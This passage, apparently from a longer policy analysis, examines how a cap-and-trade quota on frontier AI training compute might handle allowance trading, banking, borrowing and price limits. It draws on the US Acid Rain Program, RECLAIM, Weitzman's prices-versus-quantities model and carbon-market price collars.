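The regulator could let licensees sell one year's allowances but not their percentage share of future caps. Collinge and Oates (1982), in *Efficiency in pollution control in the short and long runs*, proposed rental permits for pollution. Leasing compute allowances would save as much in a given year as unrestricted trading. A company that leased out its allowances would still receive its full share the next year, so a bad year would not remove it from the frontier permanently. The regulator could also change the rules more easily, because nobody would have paid billions for a permanent right.

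Leasing would not limit the largest run, since a developer can use leased allowances on a single model just as it can purchased ones. It may also create companies that live off leasing their quotas and do no training. *The Elephant in the Room* (Pinkerton and Edwards, 2009) reports that holders of halibut quota in British Columbia were leasing out nearly four fifths of it by 2006, and that fishermen often paid them around 70 per cent of the value of the catch. At $1 million an allowance, E could close its research department and collect $400 million a year from A. A rule that licensees lose any quota they have not used themselves for two or three years would prevent this, but it would also encourage wasteful training.

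### Resale through the regulator

In a fourth arrangement, licensees sell allowances only through the regulator, which auctions them and passes the money to the seller. A seller then cannot refuse to deal with a particular rival or hide a payment in a larger contract. The regulator can also turn away any buyer whose purchase would exceed a limit.

Large bidders can cause problems in auctions too. If everyone pays the same price, each company has a reason to understate how much it wants, because this lowers the price of everything it buys. Montero explains that the price can end up far below the competitive level even with many bidders. He proposes giving each bidder a rebate, so that it pays only what its purchases cost the others. Each company then does best by bidding honestly, and the regulator doesn't need to know the companies' costs.

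He tested this in a simulation of the five plants on the Bío-Bío River. A uniform pollution standard would cost them $11.7 million a year. With the auction, they would spend $3.8 million on reducing pollution and about $2.5 million on permits. One of the five, a paper mill, would still pay more than under the standard.

For compute, the rebates would look very unfair. If the regulator sold all 8,000 allowances in this way, A would pay about $0.8 billion for 3,600, or $220,000 each, while E would pay $275 million for 300, or more than $900,000 each. A would pay less per allowance because, without A, the other four could have all the allowances they wanted for nothing, so they lose little from most of what A takes. The result is efficient, but a legislature would find it hard to explain why the richest developer paid about a quarter as much per allowance as the smallest. Montero shows that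 the regulator can return part of the revenue without distorting the incentives, but it could not make the price per allowance equal.

The auction also stays efficient if bidders form a cartel, because the members can share out what they win afterwards. But five companies that bid as one could get all the allowances for nothing, so the government would lose its revenue.

| Rule | Yearly cost of the cap | A's allowances | Main weakness |
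|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | $1.26 billion | 3,200 | Very costly if the original shares fit badly |
| Trade with a 42.5% holding limit | $1.06 billion | 3,400 | Companies can hide control through affiliates and contracts |
| Leasing only | $1.00 billion | 3,600 | Some licensees may live on rent |
| Resale through the regulator | $1.00 billion if bids are honest | 3,600 | Large bidders can push the price down |

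A new scheme that bases shares on past use could forbid trade for its first year or two, while the regulator learns to measure compute. The delay would do little harm, because the shares would still roughly match what companies need. As some companies grew and others shrank, the match would worsen, and yearly resale through the regulator would become more valuable. A limit on how much quota one company may hold would guard against hoarding, and a ceiling on compute per training run would guard against too much of it going into one model. Permanent private sales would add little to the benefits of yearly resale and would be the hardest form of trade to reverse.

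### Sales to a rival country's companies

In an international scheme, governments may object to sales that their companies want to make. Suppose again that A, C and E are in one country and B and D in another, and that each country receives 4,000 allowances. With free trade, B and D would sell 1,000 allowances to the first country's developers for $1 billion. They would give up training worth about $0.5 billion to them, leaving a gain of about $0.5 billion. But the first country's share of frontier training would rise from 50 to 62.5 per cent.

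A government that saw AI as a military or economic contest would probably not accept that for $0.5 billion. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and permission to train with 10^27 FLOP might help a rival as much as the chips themselves. Selling allowances would also undermine the division of the production caps that the two governments had agreed, because either side could buy a larger share from the other's companies. *Plan A by AI 2040*, an online review of the AI Futures Project's scenario, expects this division to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because no formula stands out as a fair balance between the United States and China.

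The scenario lets companies trade production permits freely. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that a small group would still own the hardware, even if governments shared the permit revenue among their citizens. Governments would probably care even more about which country the owners were in.

In the example, a ban on foreign sales would cost the two countries together $1 billion a year in forgone gains, because A, C and E would value another allowance at $2 million while B and D would have all they wanted. A government could instead discourage foreign sales with a tax. Montero notes that a country in a carbon market could tax permit exports and defend the tax by spending the revenue on research into cleaner technology. If the second country charged $0.5 million for each compute allowance its companies sold abroad, sales would fall from 1,000 to 750 and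 the government would collect $375 million, which it could spend on safety research.

Allies might let developers trade allowances freely within the alliance and forbid trade with everyone else, as they already do with some military technology. They would need to prevent resale outside the alliance, because a company in one allied country could otherwise buy allowances and pass them to a rival. If the registry recorded which country first issued each allowance, an inspector could check whether a developer was entitled to surrender it.

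## What the US Acid Rain Program shows

The US Acid Rain Program was the world's first large cap-and-trade scheme, and it still has a reputation as a great success. Like the example compute quota, it combined a fixed total, free allowances, trading and yearly surrender. It controlled pollution well for about a decade, and then other regulations and a court ruling made its allowances almost worthless.

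### The 1990 law

Sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations forms acid rain, which damages lakes and forests. Earlier regulation had made the problem worse. To meet local air standards in the 1970s, electricity companies built more than 400 tall chimneys, which sent the gas tens or hundreds of miles downwind (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*).

In the 1980s, members of Congress introduced more than 70 bills to reduce sulphur dioxide emissions. A 1983 bill would have required the fifty dirtiest plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from chimney gas. *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues, 2000) cites estimates that this would have cost $7.9 billion to $11.5 billion a year. Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 instead limited total emissions and let each company decide how to cut its own.

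The law aimed to cut yearly emissions to 10 million tons below their 1980 level. Congress had no credible estimates of the benefits of different targets. According to Schmalensee and Stavins, it chose a cut large enough to satisfy environmental groups and near the point where further cuts were expected to become much more expensive.

The first phase began in 1995 and covered the 263 dirtiest generating units, each a boiler with its generator. These units were at 110 plants in 21 eastern and midwestern states, according to EPA's *SO2 Reductions and Allowance Trading Under the Acid Rain Program*, and companies voluntarily added another 182. The magazine Choices counts 61 electricity companies among the original participants. The second phase began in 2000 and covered about 3,200 units, nearly all the fossil-fuel generators in the continental United States, under a cap of 8.95 million tons a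 year.

### Allowances for a plant in Georgia

Each allowance permitted one ton of sulphur dioxide. The basic formula was

allowances = past fuel use × permitted rate / 2,000

Past fuel use was the average annual heat content of the fuel a unit burned from 1985 to 1987, in millions of British thermal units (mmBtu). The permitted rate was 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per mmBtu in the first phase and 1.2 pounds for most large coal units in the second. Dividing by 2,000 converts pounds to American tons.

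The law's table, reproduced in EPA's *Title IV-Acid Deposition Control* (2015), gives unit 1 of the Bowen plant in Georgia 56,320 allowances a year in the first phase. An allocation of that size means the unit must have burned about 45 million mmBtu a year. If it kept burning that much, it would be about 33,800 allowances short with coal that gave off 4 pounds of sulphur dioxide per mmBtu, and would have the same number to sell or save with coal that gave off 1 pound. From 2000, the 1.2-pound rate would cut its basic allocation to about 27,000, before small adjustments.

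This formula avoids two problems described earlier. Two large units that burned the same amount of coal received the same number of allowances even if one was much dirtier, so a company that had already cleaned up did not get fewer allowances for having done so. The base years had ended before Congress passed the law, so nobody could get a larger allocation by burning more coal. A unit that closed kept its allowances, so its owner had no reason to keep it running just to protect them.

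Congress also gave extra allowances to particular groups. Most of the first-phase units in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio shared an extra 200,000 a year until 1999. Congress set aside up to 3.5 million to reward companies that installed scrubbers, which protected mining jobs in areas with high-sulphur coal. From 2000 to 2009, up to 530,000 bonus allowances a year came on top of the cap.

Free allowances caused less concern about windfall profits in the US than they later did in Europe, because state regulators set electricity prices according to companies' costs and Congress could assume that customers would benefit. No regulator sets the prices of AI services, so licensees could keep the value of free compute allowances.

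### Monitors, the registry and the penalty

The law required monitors that continuously measured the gas leaving each unit. If a monitor failed and the owner had no satisfactory substitute data, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to assume that the unit had run without pollution controls throughout the gap. The Congressional Research Service's early report *Implementing Acid Rain Legislation* found approved monitors on 247 of the 292 units that needed them.

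The EPA recorded all allowances in a central registry, and a sale took effect only when the agency had entered it there. It also held back 2.8 per cent of allowances for sale, mostly through a yearly auction open to anyone. It had to publish the auction results, so companies could see a market price even when few of them were trading. All the money went back to the companies whose allowances the agency had withheld.

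Companies had 60 days after the end of each year to obtain any allowances they lacked. A company that was still short owed $2,000 for each excess ton, rising with inflation, and the agency deducted the missing allowances from a later year's allocation. If Bowen 1 had emitted 1,000 tons too much, its owner would have owed $2 million and lost 1,000 allowances. It could instead have bought 1,000 allowances for about $100,000 at the 1997 price of about $100 each. Schmalensee and Stavins report almost 100 per cent compliance. The fine was about 20 times the 1997 allowance price, so if compute allowances cost $1 million each, a fine at the same ratio would be about $20 million per missing allowance.

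### What trade saved

Power stations' sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 36 per cent between 1990 and 2004, from 15.9 million to 10.2 million tons, while electricity generation from coal rose by 25 per cent. Emissions reached the long-term goal of 8.95 million tons in 2007. They could lawfully exceed that figure before then because companies had cut more than required in the 1990s and saved the spare allowances.

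Allowances also cost far less than expected. During the debate over the law, industry forecast prices of up to $1,500 a ton. When the price turned out to be about $100, the head of the EPA and the chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers cited the difference as evidence that the scheme had worked.

Carlson and colleagues explain that this comparison is misleading because a low price shows that the forecasts were too high, but not that trade was the reason. To measure the effect of trade itself, they estimated what each additional ton of reduction would cost at different units, then worked out the cheapest way to meet the limit. They compared its cost with that of a rule that set the same emission rate for every unit and let companies choose how to meet it. They found that better technology had lowered the cost of cutting a ton by almost $50 over the decade before 1995, and cheaper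 fuel had lowered it by about $200. Companies would also have benefited from both under the uniform rule.

In *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017) modelled how companies chose among 72 combinations of coal supply and scrubbing for 761 coal units in 2002. They then used the model to predict what the companies would have chosen under a uniform rate with the same total emissions. They also report the savings that Ellerman and colleagues predicted in a 2000 book. The table gives yearly savings in 1995 dollars.

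| Estimate | Period | Alternative to trade | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson and colleagues, potential | First phase | Uniform rate | $250 million |
| Ellerman and colleagues, predicted | First phase | Uniform rate | $360 million |
| Carlson and colleagues, potential | Second phase | Uniform rate | $784 million |
| Ellerman and colleagues, predicted | Second phase | Uniform rate | $1.92 billion |
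| Carlson and colleagues, potential | Second phase | Compulsory scrubbers | Almost $1.6 billion |
| Chan and colleagues, from actual choices | 2002 | Uniform rate | $200 million |

Companies missed most of the possible savings at first. Carlson and colleagues calculate that they spent $280 million more than necessary in 1995 and $339 million more in 1996, which made the scheme slightly more expensive than a uniform rate would have been. Companies needed time to learn how to use the market, and some state regulators discouraged them from using it. To protect local miners, these regulators agreed in advance that companies could recover the cost of scrubbers from customers, but left them unsure whether the same applied to other methods.

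The $200 million saving that Chan and colleagues found is probably too low for the scheme as a whole. Emissions from the units they studied were still 40 per cent above those units' allocations in 2002, so their comparison assumes a looser limit than the one the scheme was moving towards. It also leaves out the benefit of keeping allowances for later years. Even so, the evidence suggests that trading saved money once the market matured, but that most of the unexpected fall in price had other causes.

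### Cheaper coal from Wyoming

Much of the cheaper fuel came from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana. In Chan and colleagues' data, its coal contains about a seventh as much sulphur as the high-sulphur coal of northern Appalachia. It is also cheap to mine, but most coal-fired power stations are far away, along or east of the Mississippi River.

Until 1976, a federal commission set railway freight rates. Laws passed in 1976 and 1980 let railways set their own rates and sign private contracts with customers. The average cost of carrying Powder River coal to midwestern power stations fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. By the early 2000s, midwestern plants could buy Powder River coal for about 97 cents per mmBtu, compared with 116 cents for high-sulphur coal from northern Appalachia. In the Northeast, the Powder River coal still cost more than the Appalachian coal.

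Emissions from the units the scheme later covered were therefore already falling between 1985 and 1993. Schmalensee and Stavins cite an estimate that railway deregulation caused about a third of the reductions in the scheme's early years, and the scheme about two thirds. Of the original 263 units, 52 per cent complied mainly by switching to cleaner coal or blending it in, which produced 59 per cent of the reductions. Scrubbers, installed on about a tenth of the units, produced another 28 per cent.

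A law that required scrubbers everywhere might have stopped companies from taking advantage of the cheaper coal. The freedom to choose how to cut emissions was very valuable, but a uniform emission rate would have provided much of that freedom without trading between companies.

### Pollution that moved east

Chan and colleagues also examined where trade had moved the pollution. They modelled how emissions from each power station travel through the air to the people who breathe them, and put a value on the resulting deaths and illness. They compared actual emissions in 2002 with a case in which each unit emitted only what its own allocation and saved allowances permitted.

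Health damage was $2.1 billion higher with trade, an increase of about 1.8 per cent. Many sellers were in thinly populated areas west of the Mississippi, while buyers were in the Midwest and East, where a ton of pollution reached more people. This increase can't be weighed against the $200 million saving to judge whether trade did more harm than good, because the health comparison covers every unit in the scheme and the cost comparison covers only 761. For those 761 units, Chan and colleagues found that health damage was $170 million lower under the scheme than under a uniform rate.

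Trading did not change the number of allowances, but it moved emissions to places where each ton did more damage. Sales to licensee A could similarly concentrate compute in one large training run. EPA's local air limits applied no matter how many allowances a plant held, but they did not prevent this extra damage. A per-run ceiling in a compute scheme would likewise apply no matter how much quota a licensee held.

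### From $1,200 to 56 cents

By the late 1990s, researchers had found that sulphur dioxide did far more harm than Congress had realised, because it forms fine particles that people inhale. Schmalensee and Stavins put the scheme's benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year and its costs at $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95 per cent of the benefits came from better human health. The benefits to lakes and forests were fairly small because acidified ecosystems recover much more slowly than expected.

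This was a strong reason to lower the cap, but Title IV gave EPA no power to do so. In 2002, President George W. Bush proposed a law with a tighter cap, but it died in a Senate committee in March 2005. Two months later, his administration issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which tried to achieve the same result under other parts of the Clean Air Act. Power stations in the affected eastern states would have to surrender two additional allowances for every ton, which effectively cut the cap by two thirds. A similar rule for compute would make 8,000 allowances cover about 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 8 × 10^27.

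Companies could save existing allowances for use under the new rule, so the price rose before the rule took effect, from $273 at the 2004 auction to $703 at the 2005 auction and more than $1,200 later that year. The price also rose because hurricanes disrupted gas supplies and the railway lines from the Powder River Basin were damaged. It then fell quickly as EPA agreed to re-examine the rule and companies expected legal challenges.

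North Carolina, other states and several electricity companies sued in 2006. The states argued that the Clean Air Act required each state to keep its emissions from interfering with air quality in any other state, and that unlimited trade across state lines could not guarantee this. On 11 July 2008, a federal appeals court struck down the rule, and the allowance price fell from $315 to $115 in one day. The court later let the rule stay in force while EPA wrote a replacement, but companies knew that unrestricted trade between states would end.

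The replacement, completed in 2011, set a separate limit for each state and allowed little trade between states. A company in a state with a strict limit could no longer comply by buying allowances from other states, so it had almost no reason to buy federal allowances. At the 2012 auction, they sold for 56 cents each.

The American price collapsed because stricter rules outside the market made power stations keep reducing their emissions, which fell to 5.1 million tons in 2010. In Europe's first carbon market, the price fell because governments had issued too many allowances. Outside rules could also make the price collapse in a compute market. If per-run ceilings or court orders held the five licensees' training to 7,000 allowances' worth, the other 1,000 would be useless and the price would fall towards zero. A regulator should therefore not treat a low price as proof that training is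 unrestricted, or a high one as proof that the cap is well designed.

A collapse in allowance prices still hurts companies that planned to sell. A company that had installed a scrubber in order to sell allowances lost the expected income, while one that had delayed its own cuts and planned to buy allowances gained. Schmalensee and Stavins warn that the episode may make investors less willing to trust similar schemes in future.

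### Which of its advantages compute would share

The Acid Rain Program had several advantages that a compute quota would lack or would have to create.

| Condition | Acid Rain Program | Compute quota |
|---|---|---|
| Many participants | 61 companies at first, more from 2000 | Fails |
| Direct meter | Monitors on the gas from each unit | Could be built |
| Known ways to cut | Cleaner coal and scrubbers | Fails |
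| Stable link to harm | Steady over time, but varied by place | Fails, though a falling cap can compensate |
| One sovereign | United States | Holds only for a national scheme |
| Cap fixed in statute | 8.95 million tons | Could be built, preferably as a formula |

Even with 61 companies, the sulphur market took years to produce savings. Five licensees would have fewer possible trades to learn from, and each would know that it was trading with competitors. Lowering the licensing threshold would add participants but hardly change the market, because the largest developers would still hold most of the allowances. Supervision would be easier, however, because the regulator would audit five companies instead of thousands of generating units.

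One instrument in a power station's chimney can measure all the gas it releases, but no single meter could measure all of a developer's training, which may be spread over several data centres, some of them rented, and may share chips with exempt work. EPA's rule for missing data would be easier to copy. If a licensee lost a month's records for 100,000 H100s, the regulator could assume the chips had trained models at full speed all month and deduct about 260 allowances. At the usual 40 per cent utilisation, the same month's training would use only about 104, so the licensee would have a good reason to keep its records safe.

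A more serious problem is that developers have no known way to take the danger out of a training run and keep the useful model. An electricity company could use scrubbers to remove most of the sulphur from its emissions and still sell the same amount of electricity. Developers can train less or find methods that get more capability from each operation. Cheap low-sulphur coal lowered the price of sulphur allowances by reducing emissions, but better training methods would lower the price of compute allowances while producing the capability that the cap was meant to restrain. A low allowance price could then be a sign that the quota was failing. Christoph's safety multiplier treats good safeguards somewhat like scrubbers, but no instrument can measure how much of the danger they remove.

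The harm from a ton of sulphur dioxide depended on where it went, but it did not rise rapidly from year to year. The second phase could therefore keep the same cap indefinitely and still protect people. A compute cap has to keep falling because better methods get more out of the same amount of compute. If efficiency triples each year and the regulator lets effective compute double each year, the cap falls by about 87 per cent in five years. By contrast, the move to the 1.2-pound rate cut Bowen 1's basic allocation only once, by 52 per cent, and the company had known about the cut for most of a decade.

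The US government had legal authority over every power station in the 48 contiguous states, and a company could not move a power station abroad to escape the law. A government that set a national compute quota would have the same authority over domestic developers, but they could rent chips in other countries. Under an international quota, no single legislature or court would have authority over all the member countries. Even a single national government does not guarantee consistent policy. In the United States, state governments and a federal court ended interstate trading that a federal agency had approved.

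Writing the cap into law gave companies confidence to invest. Title IV required EPA to publish final allocations for 2000 and 2010 by the end of 1992, and the scheme faced less litigation than most environmental programmes. But because the law fixed the cap, EPA could not change it when scientists learned how harmful the pollution was. A compute law could avoid this problem by setting a formula for the cap instead of a number. It should also say what happens to existing allowances if the regulator tightens the cap in an emergency.

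Passing such a law might be the hardest part. The 1990 amendments passed the Senate by 89 votes to 11 and the House by 401 to 21, with large majorities of both parties. In 2009, a bill for a carbon market passed the House by only 219 to 212, with support from 4 per cent of Republicans. The Senate abandoned its own version the next year, after opponents attacked the idea as "cap-and-tax". A compute quota would need broad enough support for it to survive a change of government, because developers could otherwise delay their cuts and wait for repeal.

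Title IV defines an allowance as a limited authorisation to emit, not a property right, and provides that nothing in the law restricts the government's power to limit or end that authorisation. This clause would be worth copying almost word for word for compute allowances. Without it, a licensee that had paid billions of dollars for allowances could demand compensation whenever the regulator reduced their value.

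## Saving, borrowing and price limits

Most emissions schemes let companies bank unused allowances for later years, but few let them borrow allowances from future years. Some regulators also change the supply of allowances to keep the price within limits. Under compute quotas, each of these practices could let a developer train a more capable model than the yearly cap would otherwise permit.

### Why emissions schemes allow saving

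A company's need for emission allowances varies with the weather and the economy. If allowances expire every December, their price can drop to almost nothing after a mild year and jump after a harsh one. Saving allowances smooths the price, because companies keep spare ones when they are cheap and use them when they are expensive. It also rewards early cuts, such as those power companies made in the first phase of the Acid Rain Program. Saving does little harm to the climate, because a tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same damage if a factory emits it a few years later.

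AI developers would have good reasons to save allowances too. A hardware fault in November might leave a licensee with 300 allowances it could not use by the end of the year. Letting unused allowances expire would also penalise a licensee that stopped a run to investigate a safety problem, which would give it a reason to continue the run.

### Three years of savings in one year

Licensee A has a quota of 3,200 allowances a year. Suppose the cap stays fixed and A uses only 2,400 allowances in each of three years, saving 800 each year. In the fourth year it can use 5,600 allowances (5.6 × 10^27 FLOP), which is 1.75 times its quota. If all five licensees saved a quarter of their quotas in the same way, they could use 14,000 allowances in the fourth year under a cap of 8,000.

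A would need about 448,000 H100s running all year to use that much, 40 per cent more than it would have used in the first year with no cap. It could rent them or divert them from serving customers. If task length grows with compute as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, the extra compute would let A's best model complete tasks that are about 29 per cent longer. Six months of better methods, improving threefold a year, would achieve roughly the same gain.

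Better methods also make saving more attractive. If efficiency triples every year, an operation in the fourth year achieves as much as 27 in the first. By saving, A gives up effective compute equal to 10,400 first-year allowances over three years, but it gets the equivalent of 64,800 in the fourth year, about six times as much. Saved carbon allowances never gain in this way. But A would have to train a quarter less for three years while its rivals released new models, and the resulting loss of customers might outweigh the later advantage.

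A falling cap makes the problem worse. If the regulator cuts the cap by a third a year, A's quota falls to about 950 allowances in the fourth year. If A had saved a quarter of each earlier quota, it could use about 2,640 allowances that year, or 2.8 times its quota. This would undo much of the cut the regulator made to offset better methods.

### Expiry, discounts, holding limits and a ceiling

The table shows what A could do in the fourth year under a fixed cap if it saved 800 allowances a year, or as many as the rules let it keep.

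| Rule | Allowances A can use | Multiple of its quota | Largest run within the year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited saving | 5,600 | 1.75 | 5.6 × 10^27 |
| Expiry after one year | 3,200 | 1.00 | 3.2 × 10^27 |
| Savings lose two thirds of their value each year | 3,585 | 1.12 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| Savings limited to 10% of the quota | 3,520 | 1.10 | 3.5 × 10^27 |
| Unlimited saving with a per-run ceiling | 5,600 | 1.75 | 1 × 10^27 |

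Expiry is the simplest rule, but it encourages licensees to use up their allowances in December on training of little value. It also still lets A use two years' quotas for a single run of 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP, by starting a model in one year and finishing it in the next. The run would take about 19 months on the 320,000 H100s that A would have used without a cap.

A yearly discount on saved allowances offsets the growth in efficiency. If methods become three times as efficient in a year, the regulator counts each saved allowance as a third of an allowance, so that it permits the same effective compute as before. The regulator already needs an estimate of efficiency growth to set the cap, although the discount would give licensees another reason to dispute it. The NOx Budget programme, a market for nitrogen oxides from power stations in the eastern United States, had a milder discount, which applied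 only once the total carried over exceeded 10 per cent of the year's allocation. Regulators feared that power companies would save allowances through several cool summers and then use them all in a hot one. Saving compute allowances creates a similar danger.

A holding limit needs no estimate of efficiency. It must cover saved allowances that a licensee buys from others, or one licensee could pay another to save on its behalf. Total training could still exceed the cap, because if all five licensees carried over 10 per cent, they could use 8,800 allowances in one year.

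Only the ceiling directly limits the size of a model, provided that it covers all of the model's training across years. But A could still use its saved quota for five runs of 10^27 FLOP and a smaller one, or for experiments. A regulator could sensibly combine a per-run ceiling with a carry-over of 5 or 10 per cent, enough to cover a hardware fault or a short pause.

### The RECLAIM price spike

RECLAIM, the southern Californian market, shows what can happen when allowances expire. It began in 1994 and covered more than 350 facilities that emitted nitrogen oxides. Each credit was valid for one year. Each facility followed one of two compliance cycles, six months apart, but could use credits from the other cycle while they were still valid, which was the only form of saving.

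The cap fell by about 8 per cent a year until 2003 (Wyman, *RECLAIM*, 2007). But EPA's *An Evaluation of the South Coast Air Quality Management District's Regional Clean* (2002) reports that the first allocations exceeded actual emissions by 40 to 60 per cent in the early years. Credits for the current year cost $26 a ton in 1994 and still only $451 in 1998. Many companies assumed that credits would stay cheap and bought them instead of pollution controls.

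By 1999 the cap had fallen almost to the level of actual emissions. Then drought reduced the supply of hydroelectric power in the summer of 2000, and power companies restarted old, dirty boilers. California's newly deregulated electricity market let them pass the cost of credits on to customers. They held about 14 per cent of the year's allocations but bought 67 per cent of the credits that expired that December, according to *Report on Potential Backstop Measures to Stabilize NOx RECLAIM Trading Credits Prices* (2001) by South Coast AQMD, which ran the market. Credits for 2000 averaged $4,284 a ton when traded in 1999. In the first ten months of 2000 they averaged either $39,000 or $45,000 (the report gives both figures). Several facilities closed temporarily because selling their credits had become more profitable than making their products.

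The rules required the agency to evaluate the programme and propose changes if the average price passed $15,000 a ton, but the agency had no reserve of credits to release. Its board acted in May 2001, almost a year after prices began to climb. It removed the large power producers from the market and let them exceed their allocations for a fee of $7.50 a pound, or $15,000 a ton.

Saving might have helped in 2000, because companies would have entered the year with spare credits. But EPA thinks it would have made matters worse, because companies would have saved the surplus from the generous early years and put off buying pollution controls for even longer. The agency suggests that companies save money instead, and buy credits when needed. This would suit compute well, because if A saves $800 million instead of 800 allowances, it can outbid its rivals in the fourth year but cannot raise the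 total.

### Borrowing from future quotas

If A could borrow all of next year's quota, it could use 6,400 allowances this year and none next year. Its two-year total would not change, but it would immediately have a much more capable model, and the regulator could not take back what A learned or earned from it.

A would also have a strong reason to avoid repaying, because the 3,200 allowances it owed would cover three times as much effective compute next year as they did when A borrowed them. It could tell the government that a year without training would ruin the company and help foreign rivals, and a government that valued its leading developer might well give in. When RECLAIM credits became scarce, companies and officials discussed relief that included waiving fines for small excesses and postponing the final cuts from 2003 to 2005. If A went bankrupt before it repaid, nobody would repay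 the allowances unless the law passed the debt to whoever bought A's models and data centres.

The economist Martin Weitzman (2018) notes in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that companies in existing schemes can rarely borrow allowances. But the usual penalty for a shortfall works like a loan, since the company repays the missing allowances from its next allocation and pays a fine, which acts as interest. A compute regulator could accept this for shortfalls of 1 or 2 per cent, which may come from counting errors. To prevent larger shortfalls, it would need to stop the training before the licensee ran out of allowances.

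### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

These questions involve a choice between fixing the amount of training and fixing its price. A regulator that knew every licensee's costs could get the same result from a cap or a tax. In practice it doesn't know them, so a tax leaves the total amount of training uncertain and a cap leaves the price uncertain. Weitzman worked out which uncertainty does less damage in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974).

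For compute, let q be the amount of training that licensees give up, C(q) the cost to them and B(q) the benefit to society. Marginal benefit is the harm that giving up one more unit avoids. The expected advantage of a price over a quantity is approximately

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, C″ is the slope of marginal cost and B″ is the slope of marginal benefit. C″ is positive, because each further cut costs more than the last. B″ is negative, because each further cut avoids less harm. A tax is therefore better when marginal cost is the steeper of the two, and a cap is better when marginal benefit is.

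In the running example, the five licensees value another allowance at $1 million when they use 8,000, and each 1,000 they give up raises that value by $0.5 million. Suppose the value could be $0.5 million higher or lower than expected. Under a cap, licensees use 8,000 allowances in either case, and the price is $1.5 million if the value is higher or $0.5 million if it is lower. Under a tax of $1 million per allowance, the price stays the same, but they use 9,000 if the value is higher or 7,000 if it is lower.

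If each 1,000 allowances of extra training raises marginal harm by only $0.1 million per allowance, the tax is better than the cap by $200 million a year under the formula. If it raises marginal harm by $2 million per allowance, the cap is better by $750 million a year. If harm rises steeply beyond some scale of training, as many supporters of a compute limit believe, the formula points towards a cap, because even a small overshoot does great harm. Weitzman's examples of such thresholds are the level of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming and the level of defence just strong enough to neutralise an attack.

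This argument has two weaknesses. First, nobody knows how much training it would take for harm from AI to begin rising steeply. If that point could be anywhere between 5,000 and 50,000 allowances' worth, expected harm rises fairly gently around 8,000, and the case for a cap is weaker. Second, the steep rise may depend on the capability of a single model rather than the year's total training, which would favour a per-run ceiling more than a cap.

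Weitzman's basic formula assumes that errors about costs and benefits are unrelated, but he adds that a cap does better if marginal cost and marginal benefit tend to rise together. A breakthrough in training methods could raise both, by making every allowance worth more to developers and every additional operation more dangerous. Under a tax, developers would then train more just when the risk had grown. *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* makes a related argument about climate policy, where many economists prefer taxes. It argues that new technology shifts both the marginal cost and marginal benefit curves, and that the relative size of these shifts matters as much as the curves' relative slopes.

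Weitzman later extended his model to saving and borrowing. A regulator sets a total for two periods, and companies choose how much of it to use in each. The model assumes that companies know their costs in both periods in advance, which favors this arrangement, but fixed yearly limits still do better when marginal benefit is steeper than marginal cost. Companies save money by moving activity to the period when it is worth more to them, but the extra harm in that period outweighs the money saved. With the steeper harm in the example, and errors about cost that are independent from year to year, unlimited saving and borrowing would do $750 million more damage over two years than fixed caps. The model treats harm in each period separately and leaves out improvements in training methods, which would make saved compute even more dangerous.

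### Price floors and ceilings

*Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) combines the two approaches. The regulator issues a fixed number of licences, charges a fee for each unit of pollution beyond them, and pays a smaller refund for each licence a company leaves unused. No company would pay more than the fee for a licence or sell one for less than the refund, so the market price stays between the two. The scheme works like a tax if the fee and refund are equal, and like a cap if the fee is prohibitively high and the refund is zero. As Weitzman points out, a well-chosen combination therefore does at least as well as either alone.

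California's carbon market, which opened in 2013, has a similar price collar. The state won't sell allowances at auction below a minimum price, which started at about $10 a tonne and rises each year by 5 per cent plus inflation. In several auctions in 2016 and early 2017, most of the allowances went unsold at the minimum price, so the state kept them off the market for a time. Since 2021 the state has also promised to sell companies, at a maximum price that began at $65 a tonne, as many extra allowances as they need to comply. It must spend the money from these sales on equal emission cuts elsewhere. This promise is untested because prices have stayed well below the maximum.

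Since 2014 the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market for power stations in north-eastern American states, has sold allowances from a limited reserve on top of its cap when the auction price reaches a trigger. Buyers took the whole reserve in both 2014 (5 million allowances) and 2015 (10 million). From 2021 the reserve was 10 per cent of the cap, and most member states also began to withhold up to 10 per cent of their allowances if the price fell below a lower trigger.

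A price floor is fairly safe for compute because it can only reduce training. Suppose demand weakened until 8,000 allowances would sell for only $0.2 million each. With a floor of $0.5 million, licensees would buy about 7,400. The regulator should cancel the other 600, since offering them again later would have the same effect as letting licensees save them. If the regulator gave allowances away instead of selling them, it would have to buy some back to support the price.

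A price ceiling can remove the effect of the cap. Suppose the cap is 8,000 allowances and a breakthrough raises their price from $1 million to $3 million each, but the regulator has promised to sell more at $2 million. It would have to issue another 2,000, and the licensees would use 10,000, as much as they would have used before the breakthrough without a cap. When California sells extra carbon allowances at its ceiling price, it can offset each extra tonne by paying for emission cuts elsewhere, but a compute regulator cannot make a dangerous model safe by paying for something elsewhere. If the regulator could sell extra allowances only from a reserve of 10 per cent of the cap, it would issue at most 800. But if A bought them all, it could use 4,000, as much as it would have used in the first year without a cap.

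### Europe's Market Stability Reserve

Europe's carbon market adjusts supply each year through its Market Stability Reserve, based on the number of saved allowances rather than their price. The EU created the reserve, which has operated since 2019, to absorb the surplus left by the recession and offset credits.

1. Each spring, the European Commission publishes the number of allowances in circulation at the end of the previous year. These are the allowances that companies have received or bought since 2008 and have not yet used.
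2. If there are more than 1,096 million, the Commission withholds 24 per cent of that number from auctions over the 12 months from September, as Carbon Market Watch (2026) explains.
3. If there are between 833 million and 1,096 million, it withholds only the excess over 833 million. At 1,096 million both rules give about 263 million, so there is no sudden jump.
4. If there are fewer than 400 million, it releases 100 million from the reserve.

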